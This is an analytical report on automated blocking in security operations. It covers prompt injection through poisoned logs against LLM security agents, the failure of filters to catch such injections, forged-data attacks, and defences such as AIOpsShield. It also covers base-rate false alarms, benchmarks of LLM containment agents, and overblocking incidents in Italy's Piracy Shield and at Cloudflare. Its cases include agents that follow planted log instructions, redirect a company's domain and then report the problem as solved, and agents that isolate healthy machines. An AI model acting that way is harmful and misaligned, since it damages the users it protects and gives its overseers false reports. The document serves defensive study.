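The choice of model clearly matters, but the first column understates the risk from some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, and it recognised the injection in 72% of trials. However, it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19% of trials with hostile records and in none with harmless ones, so the hostile text was affecting its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on hostile ones, which suggests that much of its risk did not depend on an attacker.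 Some harmless records described incidents that engineers had already resolved, to test whether a model would repeat the old repair.

Disguising a planted instruction mattered more than wording it forcefully. GPT-4o followed a record with an obvious override message in none of five trials, but followed one that cited an invented company procedure in all five. Devstral ran a planted command, and its output justified this on the grounds that the logs documented the solution. Instructing models only to report, not act, was an effective defence for all of them except Llama, but an LLM controller can't use this defence because it has to act.

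Later attacks did succeed against Sonnet. In August 2026 the security start-up Tenet demonstrated a group of attacks called GhostJacking at the DEF CON hacking conference. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes one that begins with a successful block. Cloudflare's firewall blocks a hostile request and logs it word for word. When an analyst asks an AI agent to review the event, the agent follows the attacker's instructions in the log, points the company's domain at the attacker's servers, and reports the problem as solved. This worked in nine out of ten attempts on the coding agent Claude Code. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the agent was running Sonnet 4.6.

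These were laboratory demonstrations by a company that sells protection against such attacks. But Shah used a fixed set of records, while Tenet also had one AI session rewrite an attack each time another session refused it, until the attack succeeded. A model that passes a fixed test may still fail against an attacker who can keep trying. Tenet found at least 48 organisations whose agents were connected to Cloudflare in a way that may leave them open to attack.

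### Screening for suspicious text

The easiest remedy is a filter that looks for injected text before the model reads it, but filters did badly in both sets of experiments. Pasquini and colleagues ran every line of output through three detectors. Their planted text got past Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 every time, and past the research system DataSentinel 85% of the time. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 hostile records and Google's caught none. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return.

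The filters did detect Shah's injections when the surrounding log format was removed. They look for text that resembles an attack, and a repair note inside an error log resembles ordinary work. Better training might help, but *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) shows a limit to judging text by its wording. It deals with forged notes in an agent's memory, such as a false claim that the agent has already processed some source. An automated attacker that learned from each failure did as well against a wording filter as against no defence, using plain sentences that a genuine agent might write. A filter strict enough to reject them would reject real notes too. The paper's alternative ignores the wording and checks whether the recorded step took place, and no forged note got past it.

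Another approach is to label the log fields as untrusted and tell the model so. Pandey and Bhujang combined such labels with a restricted set of answers, and average attack success fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. They tested one small model, GPT-4o mini, against attacks designed to make intrusions look harmless, so the result is only a rough guide to how well labels would prevent a wrong cut-off. Attackers can also forge labels inside the text. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe an experiment in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* in which one planted line defeated a simple check of where data came from in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working when the software around the model tied each result to the tool call that produced it and no longer trusted any statement of origin in the result itself.

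### Removing what strangers wrote

Pasquini and colleagues returned to something like the strict patterns of 2007. Their defence, AIOpsShield, removes everything an outsider could have written, without trying to decide whether the text is hostile.

Before the agent goes into service, the defenders attack their own application with a harmless marker word and search the telemetry for it. Outsiders can insert text wherever the marker appears. A language model then writes a regular expression for each kind of entry to separate the application's words from the visitor's, and software tests each expression. The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 of these expressions. Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a neutral name such as "User#12" before the agent sees the entry. The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still tell that one user has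 failed fifty times.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. The agent also performed almost as well with the defence, solving 17 of 36 fault-finding runs compared with 18 without it.

The templates have weaknesses similar to Fail2ban's. A template protects only the entries that the marker reached, and some logs may have too little structure for a pattern to separate their parts. Pasquini and colleagues recommend checking templates by hand, because automatic tests can't guarantee that a template is right for every input. Support tickets and other sources outside the telemetry need separate protection.

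A security controller would probably also lose more useful information when visitors' text is replaced with neutral names. The faults in the benchmark were things like a misconfigured port, which a visitor's text rarely helps to explain, but in an attack that text is often the evidence. In 1998, replacing the requested path with a neutral name would have hidden the letters "phf" from a detector. A conventional detector could read the raw request and pass only its verdict to the model, though the model would then have no other information about the request.

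*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drawback with a cruder method, which strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. On records in JSON, a common data format, this reduced attack success from 31–43%, depending on the model, to 3% or less. But correct answers about harmless records also fell, from over 80% to around 70%, because the stripping damaged web addresses and file paths that the model needed.

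### Forgery without instructions

In the attacks that Choi and colleagues studied, the attacker writes text in one field that imitates the punctuation of the surrounding record, so that the model mistakes part of a message for a separate record from a trusted sender. The text contains no instructions. The attack works like Cid's, but it targets a language model instead of a regular expression and is harder to prevent. An ordinary parser accepts only the exact punctuation, so a programmer can stop the attack by marking those characters as plain text. The language models still misread the record when the characters were marked this way, and even when the attacker used dollar signs instead of quotation marks.

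Defences against planted instructions mostly missed forged data. Instruction attacks on an agent running GPT-5.2 succeeded less than 1% of the time against the best of these defences, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. The agent given forged data was still doing what its user had asked, so a monitor that looked for a change of task had no change to detect.

One simple defence did work on JSON. The software added six random characters to every field name and told the model to trust only fields that carried them. An outsider can't predict the characters, and the attack success rate fell to 3% or less. Four of the six models answered harmless questions about as well as before, while the two Claude models lost five to seven percentage points. The method needs named fields, so it can't protect free text such as an incident report.

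It also can't help when someone stages an incident, as when an outsider enters wrong passwords to get the payroll clerk locked out. Every log entry is accurate, so there is no planted text to filter out, and replacing the account name with a neutral one doesn't change the pattern of failed logins.

None of these experiments tested such a case, although Pasquini and colleagues used real errors in much the same way to start their agent. Limiting the actions available to the model, as in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), could reduce the damage. A suspension tool that accepts only authenticated sessions could also help.

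## False alarms without an attacker

Automatic blocking can cut off the wrong people even when nobody is trying to trick it. Legitimate users far outnumber attackers on most networks, so a small error rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that an intrusion detection system is therefore limited more by its false alarm rate than by the share of attacks it catches.

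### One hostile session in 50,000

The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson (2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, the test detects 99 of the 100 who are ill but also gives a positive result to nearly 10,000 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

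The same arithmetic applies to network traffic. Suppose a company's firewall handles a million sessions a day, of which 20 are hostile. Its detector flags 99% of the hostile sessions and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability p that a flagged session is hostile, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate:

p = (20 × 0.99) ÷ (20 × 0.99 + 999,980 × 0.001) = 19.8 ÷ 1,019.8 ≈ 1.9%

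Each day the firewall makes about 20 correct blocks and, across all employees and customers, 1,000 wrong ones. That total is hard to tolerate, even though an employee who opens ten sessions a day would lose only about one every hundred days.

Catching more attacks would hardly change p, because even a perfect detection rate would add only one correct block every five days. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would still leave 100 wrong blocks a day, or five for every correct one. For half the blocks to be correct, the detector could wrongly block only one legitimate session in 50,000.

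The number of hostile sessions matters just as much. If a worm sent 20,000 of them in a day, the same detector would block 19,800 of them and 980 legitimate sessions, so p would be 95%. Once the worm was gone, p would fall back to 2%, even with the same settings.

A vendor's "99%" can therefore mean very different things. Microsoft's figure for its automatic attack disruption refers to p. To match it, the detector in the example could wrongly flag only one legitimate session in five million. The usual way to raise p is to combine signals. If a second detector with the same error rates checked every flagged session, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, p would rise from 2% to 95%. In practice the mistakes overlap, because unusual but harmless traffic tends to trigger both.

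### When a block pays

A low p does not by itself make blocking a mistake. Let A be the average loss that a correct block averts, and B the average loss from a wrong one. Blocking pays when

p × A > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently A > B × (1 − p) ÷ p.

In the example, (1 − p) ÷ p is about 50, so A must be at least about 50 times B. If a wrong block costs 40 dollars in lost orders and support calls, a correct one has to avert at least 2,000 dollars of damage on average. With Microsoft's p of 99%, A would only have to be 1/99 of B.

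A is only the damage that the block prevents. It excludes whatever the attacker did before the block took effect, so it can be much less than the total damage from the attack. B depends on the action. Dropping one connection may delay a customer by a few seconds, while disabling an account can make someone lose a day's work, so the same alert may justify the first and not the second. A time limit on the block also reduces B. Some targets belong on a protected list because B is so large that no realistic p would justify blocking them.

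The formula also assumes that a correct block harms only the attacker. That is reasonable for an attacker's own address, but not for a hijacked laptop or account, because the rightful owner loses access too. Blocking then causes roughly B in harm whether or not the alarm was right, so it is worthwhile only if p × A > B.

### From the test bench to the live network

Operators rarely know p before they install a product, and a laboratory test can mislead them. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* tested two network intrusion prevention devices. The devices produced no false positives on the test bed, which the testers found unsurprising because they had generated the traffic themselves. On the magazine's live network, the devices produced numerous false positives at first. They flagged routine messages from routers and network-management tools, the length of some web headers, and a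 Mac version of AOL's chat program, whose traffic seemed to contain a suspicious encoding.

Tuning reduced the false positives considerably, and the testers became confident that both devices would block known attacks. They remained unconvinced by the features for detecting unknown attacks. These features look for departures from a protocol's official rules, but software companies often break those rules in legitimate programs.

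Network Computing advised its readers to disable all blocking until they knew exactly what it would block, and then to block a single packet or connection where possible, instead of an address. It also told them to distrust any vendor's claim of a low false positive rate, since the vendor has never seen the customer's traffic. (By the same reasoning, Microsoft's 99% describes its customers as a group, and a company with unusual software may do worse.)

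Scarfone and Mell (2007) gave similar advice in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published by the US standards agency NIST. They wrote that reducing false positives usually means missing more attacks. Many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks and have analysts sort through the extra alarms, an approach that suits alarms better than automatic blocks.

Their word for adjusting a system to improve its accuracy is tuning. It can mean:

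- changing a threshold, such as the number of failed connections allowed in 60 seconds;
- listing trusted hosts whose known behaviour the system should ignore;
- switching individual alerts on or off, and choosing which of them may trigger a block;
- on some products, editing the detection code itself.

Scarfone and Mell recommend reviewing all of this periodically, because networks and threats change. They suggest testing a new installation in a test environment first, then activating a few sensors on the live network with blocking disabled. Many false positives will be the same on every sensor, so fixing them on the first few saves work on the rest. Some products also have a simulation mode for this stage. NIST released a draft revision of their guide in 2012 but retired it in 2022, so the 2007 edition is still in effect.

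Simulation mode measures p on the traffic that matters, but it can miss some false alarms. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. A system that learned what was normal during the other weeks will probably flag the job, and a two-week simulation could miss this problem because it, too, could fall between runs. Nobody complains about a simulated block, so an analyst has to work out which ones would have been wrong. A record without errors must also be fairly long to be good evidence that wrong blocks are rare. If one block in a hundred were wrong, a run of 300 correct ones would still occur about 5% of the time.

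Tuning detection rules to reduce false alarms can leave them likely to miss new types of attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this risk on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Canale's correlation rules, which check events against lists and count them over time, initially produced 4,310 false positives a day. Adding exceptions for harmless activity that repeatedly triggered the rules cut these to 62, while the share of attacks found fell only from 69% to 60%. But the tuned rules found 85% of attacks of the types that existed when Canale tuned them, and only 22% of attacks of types added later.

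### A defence that cost more than the attack

Few experiments measure both sides of the inequality, but *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) does. The researchers, from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, built a network of 37 virtual machines for a fictional organisation that tracked aircraft maintenance, bought spare parts and paid salaries. Simulated employees exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites. Now and then a simulated administrator logged in to other machines and ran commands, much as an intruder would.

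An automated attack tool called Lore then had two hours to spread from one machine, about as long as it needed when nobody defended the network. A "guided" version ignored machines off the fastest route to the payroll server. An "exploratory" version chose its targets more randomly and took over many more machines. The defender could switch a machine off or isolate it from the other parts of the network. Neither command restored a machine, so the harm from an early mistake lasted until the end.

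An outside party rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (V). The cost of each time step was the sum of:

- C + I for every machine that the attacker controlled;
- V for every machine that the defender had switched off;
- V ÷ 2 for every machine that the defender had isolated.

The payroll server had ratings of 2, 5 and 5. The penalty per step was 7 points if the attacker controlled it, 5 if it was switched off and 2.5 if it was isolated. Switching it off in advance would therefore reduce the expected penalty only if the chance of a takeover exceeded 5 ÷ 7, or 71%, while isolating it would do so above 36%. Switching off the file server, rated 2, 2 and 4, could at best leave the expected penalty unchanged, unless doing so also kept the attacker away from other machines.

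Nyberg and colleagues compared four automatic defenders. One did nothing, and another, a heuristic, acted against any machine on which it detected a sign of attack. The other two had learned by trial and error in a simulator, one of them with false and missing alerts mixed into its training. Every 30 seconds, the software checked for new alerts and let the defender choose one action. Each type of defender had about 30 of the 134 runs. Five people with experience of log analysis also acted as defenders, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one.

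The table gives the mean costs with simulated employees present. Lower is better.

| Defender | Guided: total | Guided: from attack | Guided: from defence | Exploratory: total | Exploratory: from attack | Exploratory: from defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2,883 | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Heuristic | 9,525 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Learned | 13,205 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
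| Learned with false alerts | 5,812 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

Against the guided attacker, the heuristic halved the damage from the attack, but the total damage, including the harm from its own blocks, was more than three times as high as if it had done nothing. Switching off one machine with the top availability rating for the whole two hours adds 1,200 points to the total. The heuristic's blocks did as much damage as switching off nearly seven such machines for that long, compared with three and a half for the better learned agent and less than one for the people.

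Much of this came from the simulated employees' ordinary work. Without them, the heuristic's total against the guided attacker was 4,721, about half as much. Their activity nearly doubled the rate of false alerts, from 1.7% to 3.3% per time step for each kind of attack step. It also raised the heuristic's attack cost from 931 to 1,479. Nyberg and colleagues think the attacker may have gained time while the defender was busy with false alerts.

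The exploratory attacker did enough damage to make defence worthwhile, at least for a careful defender. The better learned agent did better on average than doing nothing, but its results varied widely and there were few runs per condition, so the lead could be chance. The human defenders did far better than both that agent and doing nothing. They suffered no more damage from the attack than the most aggressive agent did, and their defence cost was less than a tenth of that agent's.

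Five people are too few for a firm estimate of human skill. Against the guided attacker, only one of the three beat doing nothing. The ratings also favour availability, and a company guarding secrets would set them differently. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the machines, because people saw the alerts on the monitoring system's dashboard while the agents received a simplified version. The researchers had designed that version to miss as little as possible, even if that meant more false alerts. Some of the human advantage may therefore have come from better information. None of the agents was a language model, which could have read the same alerts as the people.

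A simulation mode would not have revealed several of the project's mishaps, because they happened only once blocks took effect. The first version of the isolation command also cut machines off from the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what happened on them. The simulated employees turned machines back on after the defender had switched them off, until the researchers removed that ability. At one stage Lore was broken, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it until they compared the results with those of the defender that did nothing.

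### Language models as judges of alerts

Language models can use far more context than the heuristic could. In Canale's simulation, the detection software sent a model each alert, along with up to 25 of the events behind it and facts about the person, such as their role, usual hours and whether they were on call. The model could dismiss the alert or leave it for an analyst.

Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite each dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, reducing them from 32.7 a day to 3.3 and 2.7 respectively. But of the 39 attacks that the software had detected, Gemini 4 dismissed every alert for 12, and flash-lite did so for 17. Without the facts about people and machines, flash-lite let through as many false alarms and missed more attacks. When Gemini 4 could investigate with tools, it kept alerts for three more attacks but let through 9.3 false alarms a day.

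In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency to dismiss too many alerts. They gave LLM agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a multi-stage attack scenario, and let the agents search the surrounding logs. Five common designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Four of the five dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned nothing, as if an empty search proved the alert was harmless. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

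Their own design has one agent propose a decision, another challenge it, and a third judge between them. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. The design missed 3.1% of the 225 attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 11 of the 1,022 harmless ones. This is a good result, but the alerts were easy to classify. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have found two more attack alerts than the new design, with no false positives. On a live network, broken links and badly written programs also cause failed web requests. Like Network Computing's test bed, the data include too little harmless traffic that looks like an attack.

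*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tries to supply such cases, using recorded traffic in which detectors raised alarms over harmless activity. The question, as in the work of Tsegai and colleagues, is whether the alarm is genuine, and nobody loses access if the answer is wrong.

### Language models that can block

Canale also simulated acting on the model's verdicts automatically. Whenever the model classified an alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence, the system isolated the person or machine concerned. It did this 16 times a day, and two of those were mistakes, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Requiring 95% confidence reduced this to 14 isolations a day, with 1.3 mistakes. Automatic containment was faster than sending every alert to a person, but it stopped 17 attacks instead of 32, partly because the model had dismissed some of the attacks.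 The scored part of the run lasted only a day and a half, so the error rates are based on only a few mistakes.

With 14 correct actions out of 16, p is 88%, and a block is worthwhile if A is more than a seventh of B. This is far better than the firewall's ratio of 50, but the model accounts for only part of the improvement. Earlier stages had already filtered hundreds of thousands of events a day, and 57% of the alerts that reached the model were genuine. The model improved the odds that an alert was real by a factor of about five. The same improvement on the firewall's 1,020 daily alerts would still leave nearly ten wrong blocks for each correct one. A model's accuracy on a test with many attacks is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a quiet network.

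In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models tools to isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts while a simulated attacker advanced from a phishing email to stealing data. Each model played 40 episodes of up to 15 steps. It gained one point for each correct containment and lost half a point for each wrong one, up to a limit. It also gained points for identifying the attack correctly and avoiding planted instructions.

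| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions preceded by a check of trusted evidence | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 2.37 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often blocked other things as well. GPT-5.2 typically began acting at the fourth step, before it had gathered much evidence, while Sonnet 4.5 waited until the tenth or eleventh. Barnes concludes that the models can detect threats but lack restraint, though Sonnet shows some.

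All four models made about 0.43 wrong containments for every correct one, which puts p at roughly 70%. Sonnet therefore appears to have judged individual targets no better than GPT-5.2 did. It made fewer mistakes per episode mainly because it acted in fewer episodes. Every episode contained a real attack, so by not acting it left more than a third of the attacks uncontained.

The scoring rule also favors aggressive defenders. A correct action gains a point and a wrong one loses half a point, so A is twice B and acting raises the expected score whenever p exceeds one third. The two models that acted most often had the highest scores. Barnes acknowledges that a high score can hide failure in practice. The test may also have encouraged the models to act, because the instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use and no episode was a false alarm from start to finish. Every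 scenario also contained planted instructions, but these account for only part of the errors, since even the most effective kind worked 15–25% of the time.

All four models now have successors, and newer models are strong investigators. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) had models answer questions about two recorded incidents by searching the logs. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1%, although some models could answer many of the questions from memory because the incidents have been public for years. Kassianik and colleagues call their test cost-aware, but it counts only what the company spends on the model and its tools. It would not detect whether an agent that solved a case at low cost had also isolated three healthy machines.

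### Tests that leave out the wrong blocks

Other tests let the models take defensive action but don't measure how it disrupts legitimate users. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), LLM defenders protected networks against an LLM attacker, and in some scenarios they stopped it completely. The score was the number of machines the attacker took over or secret files it captured, so a defender that unplugged every machine at the start would also have had a perfect score. One small model locked itself out of the network it was protecting. The lockout affected the score only because it helped the attacker, which took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

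Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, trained a model to plan a company's recovery from an attack, and its plans were up to 23% faster than those of leading general models. The model minimises the total time the recovery actions take. Isolating a healthy machine by mistake adds only the few seconds needed to isolate it, no matter how long its users go without it.

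Two tests from 2025 come closer to measuring disruption. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, defenders must repair a server under attack while a status page shows whether its service still works. The page would show an outage but probably not a block on a single customer. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* puts simulated users on the network alongside the attacker and includes defenders that do nothing for comparison. The same comparison revealed the broken attacker in the KTH experiment.

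Differences like these make it hard to compare results across the field. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers and concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. An operator choosing an LLM controller still needs to find p for its own network. The surest way is still the one Network Computing recommended for intrusion prevention devices, which is to run the system with blocking disabled and check what it would have done.

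## Blocking the wrong target or too much

A cut-off can go wrong even when the alarm is genuine. The attack or illegal site is real, but the order cuts off something else, or cuts off thousands of bystanders along with the culprit. A low false positive rate does not prevent these errors, because it reflects only whether the alarms were genuine.

### What an address identifies

An IP address doesn't identify a particular person or service, and many often share one. A browser includes the site's name in its request, so one web server can host dozens of unrelated sites at a single address. Prado points out in *Live-Event Blocking at Scale* that the same machine may also handle email and DNS. When a customer leaves, the hosting company passes the address on to another customer.

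Users share addresses too. Everyone in a hotel usually appears on the internet under one address, and a mobile network can put thousands of phones behind one. If the person guessing the payroll clerk's password is in a hotel, blocking the address cuts off all the other guests as well.

Content delivery networks (CDNs) share IP addresses most heavily. These companies, of which Cloudflare is one of the largest, deliver other firms' websites from their own machines, and tens of thousands of sites can use the same address.

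### Who can order a block in Italy

Italy uses address blocking nationwide against illegal streams. The communications regulator, AGCOM, runs the blocking platform, Piracy Shield, under a law of July 2023. The platform at first covered only live sport, mainly football, but since March 2025 it has also covered films and television series. People choose the targets, and almost everything after that is automatic.

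AGCOM's *Allegato B delibera 209/25/CONS* (2025), the current text of the rules, sets out the procedure for live broadcasts:

1. A rights holder asks AGCOM for an urgent order against an illegal stream, and AGCOM decides within three working days.
2. Once the order exists, the rights holder can add any further domain name or address that carries the same content. It has to supply evidence for each one.
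3. The platform passes the additions to internet providers, which must block them within 30 minutes.

The second step gives a private company the power to cut off a target nationwide. When the scheme began, the law allowed blocks only on addresses used solely for illegal activity. An October 2024 amendment changed "solely" to "predominantly", which the law doesn't define, according to *90th Minute*, a study by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, led from the University of Twente. *90th Minute* also reports that the platform stores the evidence for later, and that neither AGCOM nor the providers assess it before the block. The 2025 rules require AGCOM to check that each report is complete and in the proper form, but a complete report can still name the wrong target.

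The rules otherwise rely on rights holders to be careful. They must exercise the greatest diligence and may not report anything with a high risk of overblocking. AGCOM can suspend a rights holder's access to the platform for breaking the rules.

The platform had its first serious accident in February 2024, within weeks of its launch, when somebody reported a Cloudflare address and more than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy. In *Blocking and Censoring the Italian Internet for Football Reasons*, a talk to network operators, Stucchi puts the outage at around 40 hours. The platform had no procedure for removing a block at the time.

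### The night Google Drive went down

At 18:56 on Saturday 19 October 2024, a rights holder submitted a ticket to block drive.usercontent.google.com, a domain that Google Drive needs to work. The ticket also listed an address belonging to Google, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Blackout in Italy After Another Major Anti-Piracy Blunder*. By about 21:00, almost nobody in Italy could use the service, and people who tried to open their files saw a notice about piracy.

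AGCOM's platform lifted the block at about 00:20, nearly five and a half hours after the ticket. Twelve hours after the block, 13.5% of users still could not reach the address and 3% could not look up the name, according to figures from CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google, quoted in TorrentFreak's *Tech Industry Urges EU to Halt Italy’s Overreaching Anti-Piracy Measures*. Part of the delay came from DNS caching, in which computers keep an earlier answer, here the wrong one, until it expires.

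TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield Crisis Erupts as AGCOM Board Member Slams Huge Toll* attributes the report to an error by DAZN, a sports streaming company. Stucchi mentions speculation that someone had stored lists of pirate streams on Google Drive. If so, DAZN may have identified a real offender but blocked the whole service that held the offender's file. In this case, blocking by domain name would have been as harmful as blocking by IP address, because all Google Drive users rely on the same domain name.

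Piracy Shield had a protected list, but Google Drive wasn't on it. TorrentFreak's *Google Victim Blamed For Piracy Shield Blunder, Warning Over Infiltration Risk* (2024) reports that AGCOM commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio blamed Google, saying its details could have been added in advance if it had registered with the platform. The responsible minister, Adolfo Urso, told parliament that "The platform works" and that more operators should help to fill the list, according to Cronache della Campania (2024). Both answers make services responsible for their own protection, but AGCOM didn't need Google's cooperation to know that millions of Italians use Google Drive. An engineer could have listed the country's hundred most popular services in an afternoon.

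Capitanio also pointed out that the platform had blocked 600 domain names and 200 addresses on the same day without trouble. If all of those were correct, more than 99.8% of the day's blocks hit a pirate service, which is better than the precision Microsoft promises for its attack disruption. But that rate counts every block equally, and the one remaining block affected millions of people. In the earlier inequality, B for that block was so large that the other 800 could hardly make up for it.

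### Blocks that outlast the pirate

Italian blocks have no fixed end date. Under the 2025 rules, AGCOM lifts blocks at least six months old when the providers' blocking systems reach maximum capacity. Rights holders can also ask AGCOM to lift blocks they requested.

Providers must act on a blocking order within 30 minutes. Recipients of the order can complain to AGCOM within ten working days of the block, and anyone else with a recognised interest can complain within ten working days of learning that the block lacks a legal basis. AGCOM then has ten working days to decide, and the block stays in force meanwhile, so the owner of a wrongly blocked shop may wait two weeks for an answer.

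The owner must also find out about the block first. AGCOM doesn't publish the list and has refused requests for it under freedom of information rules. Since 2025 a website has let people check one name or address at a time, but that helps only someone who already suspects Piracy Shield.

### Counting the bystanders

Because the blocklist was secret, Sommese and colleagues used a list leaked on the software site GitHub. They checked its entries against AGCOM's lookup page and a similar page from the Italian provider Infotech. By 4 June 2025, the confirmed list contained 10,918 addresses and 42,654 names. AGCOM had since unblocked 56% of the names, probably to stay within an early limit on the platform's size, but only 1.4% of the addresses.

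The researchers then searched DNS records for other names that depended on a blocked address or name. They left out names that Piracy Shield had ever blocked directly, assuming that those belonged to pirates. This gave 7,114 names that were wholly or partly unreachable. Only 1,931 of them answered a web request. The researchers inspected those by hand and found 617 sites related to streaming, 510 unrelated to it and 804 that they couldn't classify.

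Address blocking affected 508 of the 510 innocent sites, and name blocking affected the other two. They included the sites of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery, as well as 19 Albanian websites that shared one address. Another 665 innocent sites had been affected in the past but had since recovered, mostly because they moved.

Affected names stayed affected for about 320 days on average. That average covers all affected names, not only the confirmed innocent sites, so the mechanic or the nunnery may have been offline for a longer or shorter time. The count of 510 is certainly too low, because it leaves out email, services without a web page and names missing from the DNS data.

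The 508 confirmed cases came from 131 addresses, 1.2% of those on the list. Checking how many names used each address before blocking it would probably have prevented much of the damage with little loss of enforcement, but it would not have helped people who started using a blocked address later. At least 453 addresses went onto the leasing market after Piracy Shield had blocked them, and 451 of those remained blocked, so their new users had rented addresses that didn't work in Italy.

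In May 2024, a Portuguese hosting company was renting an IP address from the German provider Hetzner that Piracy Shield had blocked in February. Whoever ran the original stream had presumably stopped using the address months before. For 16 days, the block affected at least 325 of the domain names hosted there. The company noticed that email to Italian customers was failing and asked Hetzner for another address, but it never learned the cause.

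French authorities also block pirate streams, but only for a set period. Sommese and colleagues think this limit explains why the French authorities receive few complaints. The researchers recommend that Italy stop blocking IP addresses, block domain names only during the live event, notify owners and publish the blocklist immediately.

### The regulator's case

The best argument for Piracy Shield is that a football match lasts about two hours and loses most of its value when it ends, so a careful investigation would finish after the pirates had made their money. AGCOM's *Resolution No 209/25/CONS* (2025) cites a European Commission recommendation that, for this reason, calls for prompt action during live events. The resolution also describes AGCOM's copyright regulation as a European best practice, notes that Italian courts have rejected challenges to it, and maintains that AGCOM balances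 copyright against freedom of expression and other rights.

The need for speed justifies blocking quickly, but it hardly justifies keeping a block in place until the following season. It also doesn't explain why the platform can't automatically check whether a target is popular or widely shared, which would take only seconds of the 30 minutes.

Evidence that the blocking works is mixed. Pekic (2026), in *Italy*, reports an industry survey that found 37% of Italians used pirated material in 2025, with the number down 4% in a year and 7% in two. Fines and publicity could account for some of the drop, since the survey also found that 60% of people now expect offenders to be caught. Streams can also move easily. In the Twente data, 4,039 of the 6,630 blocked names with usable records later pointed to at least one address that was not on the blocklist.

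Piracy Shield has since grown, with more than 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 actions against addresses by October 2026, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator. In July, an administrative court in Rome strengthened the platform's legal position by rejecting Cloudflare's challenges and upholding a fine of 14 million euros. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* reports that Cloudflare promised to appeal and complained that private parties can block lawful content without meaningful checks. The European Commission was studying new measures against piracy, with the Italian system as a model, according to Rossi's *Pirateria online, l’UE valuta la stretta sugli hosting* (2026).

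One of AGCOM's own commissioners disputed the official figures in June and cited the 510 innocent sites (Vitale, 2026, *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri*).

### A phishing report that shut down a storage service

Cloudflare caused a similar accident on its own network on 6 February 2025. Someone had reported a phishing site on R2, Cloudflare's storage service. The employee handling the report should have disabled only the reported web address or bucket (a container for a customer's files). Instead, the employee disabled the R2 Gateway, the service that receives every customer's requests.

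The account by Cloudflare (2025) gives the times, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:12 | The employee disables the gateway |
| 08:14 | Requests to R2 begin to fail |
| 08:17 | Critical alerts reach the R2 team |
| 08:42 | Engineers find the cause in the service's deployment history |
| 08:46 | They try to turn the gateway back on, but the admin tool itself needs R2 |
| 08:57 | An operations team with deeper access starts to restore it |
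| 09:13 | R2 works again |

Every operation on R2 failed for 59 minutes. Customers of Cloudflare's video service could not upload or play anything, and some log-delivery jobs lost up to 13.6% of their data. Files already in R2 were not lost, because the gateway handles requests but doesn't store the files.

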